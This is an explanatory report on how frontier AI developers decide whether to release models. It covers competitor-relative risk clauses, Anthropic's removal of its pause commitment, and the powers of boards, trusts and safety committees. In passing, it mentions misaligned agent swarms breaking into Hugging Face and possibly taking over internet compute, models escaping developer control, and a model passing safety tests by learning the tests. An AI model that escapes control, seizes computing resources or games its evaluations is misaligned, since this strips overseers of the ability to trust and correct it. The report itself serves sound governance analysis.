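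OpenAI gave up a launch because of its own tests, though no law required it to. This is good evidence that internal alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company would stop one over a danger its customers would never notice.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it is not clear what the company had changed since its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In August it had described better methods for detecting unsafe behaviour in training, and more training in honesty about a model's actions and limits. Those measures came before the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, so they may better explain how OpenAI caught the problem than how it solved it. The later model could have passed because it behaved better, because it had learned to do well on these particular tests, or because OpenAI accepted a lower score. Publishing both models' results on the same tests would help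 outsiders distinguish between these explanations. The UK AI Security Institute's December tests don't resolve the question, since they measured how well GPT-6.2 Astra could hack with its safeguards off.

### The decisions outsiders never see

These cases can't show how often companies judge their safeguards well, because bad decisions are more likely to become public than good ones. A bad approval may lead to an incident, and a watchdog can spot a broken promise by comparing a policy with a system card. When a company quietly delays a model for a month to fix its filters, outsiders usually don't find out. Even with GPT-6.1 Astra, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it.

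Outsiders can underestimate how well a company judges its safeguards, because they see only some of its decisions. Suppose a company makes 100 of these judgements. It wrongly approves five releases, rightly delays 20 and rightly approves 75. If outsiders learn about only four of the bad approvals and one of the delays, they see four failures and one success, although the company was right 95% of the time. It is just as possible for them to overestimate the company's judgement, because some failures stay hidden from everyone, including the company, as when Anthropic did not notice its missing filters for eleven months.

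Disclosure also makes the more open company look worse. Anthropic published the filter gap partly to prompt other developers to look for similar ones, and The Next Web found that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals may have had fewer failures, or they may not have looked. Mowshowitz, however, thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the Risk Report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. He said his view depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst ones. The company did redact one incident completely. Anthropic had asked its Mythos 5 model to check the draft against internal records, and the model rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and recommended publishing an abstracted version.

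Companies could supply much of the missing information without revealing anything useful to an attacker. OpenAI's framework already commits it to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. OpenAI could publish each year how many sets of safeguards the group reviewed, how many it sent back for more work, how long those delays lasted, and how often leadership overruled the group.

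## Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several safety frameworks make a developer's obligations depend partly on how other developers behave, so a company can also loosen its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. A model that needs strong protections today might need weaker ones next month, even if the model hasn't changed.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an October 2025 brief for the research organisation GovAI (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), found wording of this kind in the frameworks of at least six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to the risk from other available models.

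### The case for marginal risk

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one sells its model without any filter against biological weapons. Anyone planning an attack can use the unfiltered model. The other company's filter still costs money and annoys legitimate biologists, but it now stops almost nobody, so removing it would add little to the total risk.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because absolute risk is hard to estimate. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

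The argument also requires that attackers know about the unprotected model and can easily switch to it, which Williams and colleagues consider questionable. Attackers must also gain nothing from using both models together, which is unlikely because models have different strengths.

Even then, the argument covers only harms for which one bad model is enough. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so a second careless developer nearly doubles the risk.

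The company must also judge whether its rival's model has crossed a threshold and whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers struggle to answer these questions about their own models, and they know much less about anyone else's.

### How two companies can loosen together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B each have a model with a 1% chance per year of contributing to a disaster. Each company tolerates a risk up to a tenth higher than its rival's, because the difference seems marginal. A loosens its safeguards until its risk is 1.1%. B compares itself with A and loosens to 1.21%. A then moves to 1.33% and B to 1.46%. After four moves each, A is at 1.95% and B at 2.14%. Both have roughly doubled their risk in steps that looked small. If they had compared themselves with the original 1% instead, neither could have gone above 1.1%.

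Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless company drops its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive.

A rule that each company must remain safer than its rival would stop the companies from repeatedly accepting more risk, but only if they measure each other's risk accurately. Suppose each overestimates the other's risk by a quarter and sets its own risk 5% below that estimate. B starts at 1%, but A thinks B is at 1.25% and raises its own risk to 1.19%. B then thinks A is at 1.48% and raises its own to 1.41%. After two moves each, A is at 1.67% and B at 1.99%, and both believe they are the more careful company. Such errors are quite likely, because outsiders cannot see many safeguards and each company has a reason to think badly of the other's.

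### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first meet five conditions:

- rigorously confirm that this has happened
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
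- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- share information to support that claim

Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The clause is still the most careful of the three companies' provisions, and its fourth condition would rule out the first slide described above. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and being "more protective" than a rival is a low bar if the rival has no safeguards.

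OpenAI was still using its existing framework when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026, but it was already rewriting that framework, and the new version may not keep the clause.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September. It can still lower its security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It also says its security recommendations have limited social value unless the whole field follows them.

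Meta's February 2025 framework builds a comparison with other models into the threshold itself. A model reaches the critical level only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two companies release models that are equally able to guide an attack. If one model were withdrawn, an attacker could still use the other, so on a literal reading neither is critical, even though the attack would be impossible if both were withdrawn.

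Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable. Marginal risk might therefore be a poor defence in court for an AI company that weakens a safeguard because its rivals lack one.

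Microsoft and Amazon refer more loosely to the help a model gives beyond existing tools. Microsoft includes open-weight models in this comparison. Anyone can download these models, and their makers cannot recall them, so releasing a dangerous one permanently raises the baseline for judging later models.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press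 the US government to act.

These were exceptions to a commitment to pause whenever Anthropic's safety measures fell behind its models. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment itself. It explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It also said that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections needed for more capable models. On the last point, it cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

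Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply with them easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and quietly redefining the safeguards would have been worse than openly backing away from the commitment.

In the rewritten policy, Anthropic also makes a collective action argument, that what is best for everyone may be a bad choice for a developer acting alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic reasons, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

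Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same case to *TIME*. He didn't think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead", and he denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and not only because of the pressure he felt when judging models. He expected a long period in which nobody could show convincingly that the risk was either low or high. He thought a company that paused during that period would seem to be crying wolf, and that some competitors close behind would see its pause as an opportunity. He allowed that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to sound the alarm, but he didn't want Anthropic committed to one in advance.

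Karnofsky also pointed out that escape clauses were part of the original idea. METR's 2023 proposal, which he helped develop, suggested that a developer might keep scaling if others' behaviour posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But a developer using the clause had to tell its employees, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers that language too strong.

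Before the rewrite, Anthropic had to pause unless a competitor's conduct justified an exception. It now promises to delay only if its competitors' position or conduct meets certain conditions.

### The three scenarios

The current policy contains commitments for three situations. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

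| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
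| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. Anthropic was probably in that position in November 2026, when it declared it had met the research threshold. OpenAI was too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lead. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic could hardly have had strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk.

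The policy still imposes some duties in a close race. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get governments to act. These duties are in addition to any approval it needs from the board and the Trust. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. These provisions make Anthropic's reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't require it to stop.

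### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many of the critics agreed that the old policy could not work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wanted people to hold the company accountable, because Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects Habryka's comments and many others.

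Habryka pointed to an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote it, Hubinger said he had been describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change.

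Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that people need commitments most when circumstances are unfavourable. He thought Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation, since the company had hoped that voluntary commitments would become law. He also thought Habryka's example from Hubinger was a poor one. But he conceded that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in making the policy sound much firmer than it was.

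Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it broke no rule by changing it. But the first policy used the word "commit", employees encouraged outsiders to rely on it, and some did. Anthropic therefore broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, even if keeping it would have been a mistake.

Karnofsky's best reply is that companies will stop admitting mistakes if every retreat from a commitment counts as dishonourable. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. Mowshowitz objects that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments. Both are right about the incentives, and a voluntary policy has no good solution to this problem, because public anger discourages sensible corrections as well as convenient retreats.

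Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he now treats its policies as statements of intent, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long, costly pause. The three scenarios deserve the same caution, since Anthropic can revise them through the procedure it used to remove its commitment to pause.

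### Would anyone have followed?

Anthropic's argument is sound if a pause would not lead any rival or government to reduce risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each contribute one point of risk. If Anthropic pauses, its point disappears, but its customers move to less careful rivals, which adds 1.2 points. Total risk rises from 5 to 5.2, so the pause does harm. If the pause also leads a rival or a government to remove half a point, the total falls to 4.7 and the pause is worthwhile.

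The answer depends on how much a pause would influence others, which nobody knows. Anthropic makes the estimate itself and loses money if it is high, so its executives could be honest and still conclude too quickly that nobody would follow.

Events in 2026 provide a little evidence that developers can survive a short delay and that rivals respond to one another, at least in what they say. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, yet it remained one of the leading companies. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, leaders of some of the largest AI companies joined in within days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But OpenAI was responding to its own incident rather than to a competitor's example, and its training pause lasted weeks, while Karnofsky was worried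 about a pause that might last years.

Williams and colleagues want more analysis and public discussion before anyone accepts competitor clauses as best practice. They leave possible remedies for industry and government to later briefs and propose no specific limits on the clauses, but their analysis suggests two. Companies could measure increases in risk against a fixed date, so that each loosening doesn't become the baseline for the next. Someone outside the company could confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker before the company reduces its own.

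### Amodei's call to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that everyone slow down to solve the collective action problem. Amodei changed position because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

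The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing unilaterally. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

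OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for collective action among developers, along with government measures to change their incentives and help monitor them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five elements for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The essay also explains how Anthropic hopes to influence competitors through a "race to the top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

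This is in tension with the argument for dropping the pause commitment. If Anthropic's example influences rivals as much as Amodei believes, a unilateral pause might influence them too. One possible answer is that rivals will copy a practice that helps them recruit but not one that stops them from selling their best models. That is plausible, but it means the race to the top works least well for the most expensive precautions.

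Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the meantime. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the length its chief executive recommends.

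Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström, who wants development to stop, supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. These figures are upper limits, because the older models could keep working on the next generation during each wait.

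Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race by racing to build superintelligence itself in order to lead on safety. If he is right, Anthropic helps cause the pace that it treats as a reason not to stop, and a marginal risk analysis that takes rivals' behaviour as fixed will underestimate the risk that Anthropic adds.

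## Safety officers, boards and trusts as internal checks

A decision to proceed needs approval from Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust only when marginal risk is central to the case for it. Otherwise, they learn of it afterwards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have committees and councils, but it is hard to tell from their titles what powers they have.

The strength of an internal check can be judged partly by who appoints, dismisses and pays its members, what form their pay takes, what information they see, whether they can stop a release, and whether they have ever done so. A body's record matters, even though it may have had no reason to act, because a legal power may not hold in practice. OpenAI's board, for example, used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023, but the dismissal lasted four days.

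### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Besides approving releases, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, makes sure the work gets enough resources, and decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. Anthropic does not specify in the policy who appoints or can remove the officer.

The post has gone to one of the company's seven founders. That founder and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, each held shares worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price. A 1% fall in the share price costs each of them about $199 million on paper, or $40 million counting only the fifth of their equity that they have not pledged to give away.

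Because the officer is a billionaire founder, he has less to lose by blocking a launch than an ordinary compliance manager, who may fear for her job. This makes him more independent of the chief executive than most safety officers are, but he also has an enormous stake in the company whose models he judges.

### The Trust and the board

The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders control 50.1% of that vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The Trust's four directors can block a proposal backed by the other three only if all four vote together.

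Jay Kreps, a director elected by the Trust, resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive entitled to break most ties. The Trust therefore lacked a working majority on the board in August, when Anthropic published the Risk Report that disclosed the missing biological filters. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

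The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of the board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The notice therefore gives management a chance to object, but not a veto.

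Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July. That makes the Trust more independent than anyone else with a say over Anthropic's releases, but a trustee can still hope for a job at the company. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee. To guard against that possibility, regulators often make officials wait a year or two before they join a company they have overseen, and Anthropic could ask the same of its trustees.

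The Trust's limited expertise in AI safety is a bigger weakness. Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. The four trustees in office in October were an astrophysicist, the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank, and Bernanke. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A sensible generalist can ask why a survey option groups a 1% chance with a 49% chance, but would probably need help to notice that testers had not tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities.

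The Trust can get that help. It receives regular briefings and every Risk Report, along with the staff's criticisms. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an external review of all or part of a report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewer needs its approval. It had not demanded one for the August report by the time that report came out. The Next Web notes that senior people inside Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the rating for misalignment risk, a dispute an outsider could help to settle. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, and the trustees may have thought that was enough. Mowshowitz thinks they should at least request a review next time.

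The Trust cannot simply forbid a release. Unless marginal risk is central to the case, it has to work through the directors it elects, who could tell the chief executive to stop the release, or replace him. This could take longer than the few days between a final decision and a launch. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

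Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Four days before Anthropic filed the prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Outsiders could therefore do little to verify the Trust's independence during its first three years.

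### OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI's weakest internal check is the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates.

The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. Altman was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but he left that September. In a document for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI made its business a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this only on conditions, some of which are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

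Under these conditions, the committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the business it oversees. Delaware News (2025) reports that the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. This is the strongest formal power any of these companies has given to an internal body. If OpenAI's executives loosened a threshold to suit a model, the committee could still halt the model's release. Because OpenAI made these promises to two states, it can't drop them by editing a policy.

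The directors of the business also have to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the states obtained. This requirement addresses the conflict of interest directly, but it works only against bias that directors can recognise in themselves, and the experiments with auditors suggest that people often can't do this.

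The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI's business, but many of the Foundation's own directors also sit on that board. KPBS (2025) reported that the Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth $130 billion, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it $1.3 billion. The Foundation's directors cannot keep that money themselves, but a fall would leave them less to give to causes they care about, which can give even well-meaning people a strong motive to protect the company's value.

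Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. OpenAI's Foundation therefore now has the kind of specialist that Anthropic's Trust lacks. OpenAI has not announced that the committee has ever halted a release, and it is not publicly known whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

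### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has two internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. According to the April 2025 post *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's chief operating officer and head of responsibility co-chair the council. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of very capable systems and recommends safety measures.

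The February 2025 version of the company's safety framework named both councils, and a compliance council at Google, as examples of bodies that would approve the response when a model neared a threshold. The current version names none, so outsiders can't tell which group must approve a release.

DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, partly so that an independent body could oversee its most powerful technology. In May 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks earlier that year. The councils' members are therefore employees of a company with no trust or foundation above it, only Alphabet's ordinary board and shareholders.

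| Body | Who appoints and dismisses? | Pay or stake | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | Has it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board for the chief executive, unspecified for the officer | About $19.9 billion in shares each | Everything | Yes | Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release |
| Anthropic: board | Trust elects four, shareholders three | Two directors are founders with the same stakes | Risk Reports and staff criticism, usually after the decision | Approval needed if marginal risk is central, otherwise by instructing or replacing executives | None announced |
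| Anthropic: Trust | Trustees choose each other | No equity | Risk Reports, staff criticism, briefings, external reviews on request | Approval needed if marginal risk is central, otherwise only through directors | None announced |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Company employees | Test results and safeguards | No, it recommends | Not applicable |
| OpenAI: leadership | Company board | Company employees | Everything | Yes | GPT-6.1 Astra |
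| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI | Safety processes and practices | Yes, even if the thresholds permit release | None announced |
| Google DeepMind: councils | Company | Company employees | Not specified | Unclear | None announced |

The people known to have held back a model are all executives, who have the most to lose from doing so. The bodies with less at stake either have weaker powers or are not publicly known to have used the powers they have. Outsiders cannot tell from an absence of vetoes whether a committee is effective. It may rarely need its veto because executives who expect a refusal fix the problem before asking for approval, or it may simply approve everything.

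### Four days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was unusually independent on paper. It ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, investors had no vote, and most of the directors who removed Altman held no equity.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was now in doubt. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

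An independent review later found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the breakdown was partly about what the board was allowed to see. A board that depends on the chief executive for its information can hardly check him, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

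The episode also complicates the idea that staff are a check on commercial pressure. In 2023 employees overturned a decision by the board meant to oversee the company by threatening to leave. It is less clear whether they would do the same if a model's release were halted. They would lose much less than if they had lost the chief executive and perhaps the share sale, and a committee could give detailed reasons, which the 2023 board never did. OpenAI's staff did not revolt when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but their own leaders had made that decision.

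### Less time to test

A committee needs good evidence to make good decisions, and staff have complained that commercial deadlines leave too little time to gather it. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now sometimes had days. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work.

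Automation may well explain some of the reduction in testing time, and a fast test can still be good. The launch party invitations are harder to excuse. If a company sets the launch date before the test results arrive, anyone who finds a problem has to argue for a delay, when executives should have to argue for the release.

Companies have also bypassed their own checks. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to approve major deployments of OpenAI's models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

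### What staff can do when they disagree

Employees can report a broken rule to someone above the people who broke it. At Anthropic they can do so anonymously and choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate, to protect employees who report from retaliation, and to give the board a quarterly summary. For complaints about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Two of the seven directors are the chief executive and the president, so the complaint may still not reach anyone outside management. Anthropic makes no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on every Risk Report.

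Staff can report only problems they know about. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the unredacted Risk Report to all employees with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 people, a minimum equal to just under 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. The company reasonably worried about leaks as it grew, but fewer people can now spot a misleading omission.

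Contracts can silence former employees. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released them from the promise. Anthropic now rules out any agreement that would stop people from raising safety concerns.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager able to deal with it. Developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing such risks, and it does not extend to talking to journalists.

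A protected channel doesn't help much if staff are afraid to disagree in their everyday work. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni claim that this has happened at OpenAI, where they worked on safety until the company fired them in 2026. A week after the firings, they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, because conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for being fired. They denied leaking to the news site *The Information*.

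This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But the three were unusually close to the evidence. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead the team that wrote safety cases. Even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know the reason for it. The committee is supposed to oversee safety processes, including whether staff dare to report bad news, so it has good grounds to investigate.

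Resignations are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of breaking a particular rule, so outsiders had little to check. Former employees have had more influence when they addressed someone with the power to act. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a court for permission to submit a brief in a lawsuit against OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The company dropped that plan the next month, after talks with the two attorneys general.

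### Boeing's employees who acted for the regulator

American aviation shows what can happen when employees check their own company's product for a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Since 2009, Boeing has chosen the engineers who check many of its designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing also pays these engineers, although the law makes them answer to the FAA.

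Some of them worked on the 737 MAX. Boeing had equipped the plane with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transport committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

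In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, while it was certifying the plane, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of such pressure and recommended that representatives be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

Delegation was only one of the causes. The FAA had a few dozen people overseeing about 1,500 Boeing representatives, and the House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. A committee appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation in January 2020 as an effective part of a system with an excellent safety record. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that replacing delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

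AI developers can make much the same argument for their internal checks. Any system of oversight will need the developers' own staff, who can examine a model months before outsiders hear of it and know which tests failed and which ones nobody ran. They can also work at the company's pace, whereas METR finished its reviews of Anthropic's February report only after the company had announced a much more capable model. When OpenAI had to decide within weeks whether Astra was Critical, few people outside the company could have done the work.

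Boeing's representatives had several advantages over the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. They had a legal duty to the FAA, which wrote the standards they applied and could refuse to certify the plane. The group's members apply OpenAI's own standard on its behalf, and leadership can reject their advice. If pressure from an employer could keep Boeing's engineers from telling a regulator about a catastrophic test result, it could presumably keep an AI developer's staff from pressing a similar finding on their own executives.

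In 2020, Congress tried to make the representatives more independent by requiring the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose and making it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel reported to the FAA that Boeing had since reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. It found that some remained, because the company could still affect the representatives' salaries and layoff ranking.

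## Outside reviewers chosen by the developer

Unlike Boeing's engineers, who depended on Boeing for their salaries, an outside reviewer isn't on the developer's payroll. But the developer usually chooses the reviewer, decides what the reviewer can see, and has some say over what the reviewer publishes. A reviewer who wants access to the next model has a reason not to criticize the current one too harshly.

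### From selection to response

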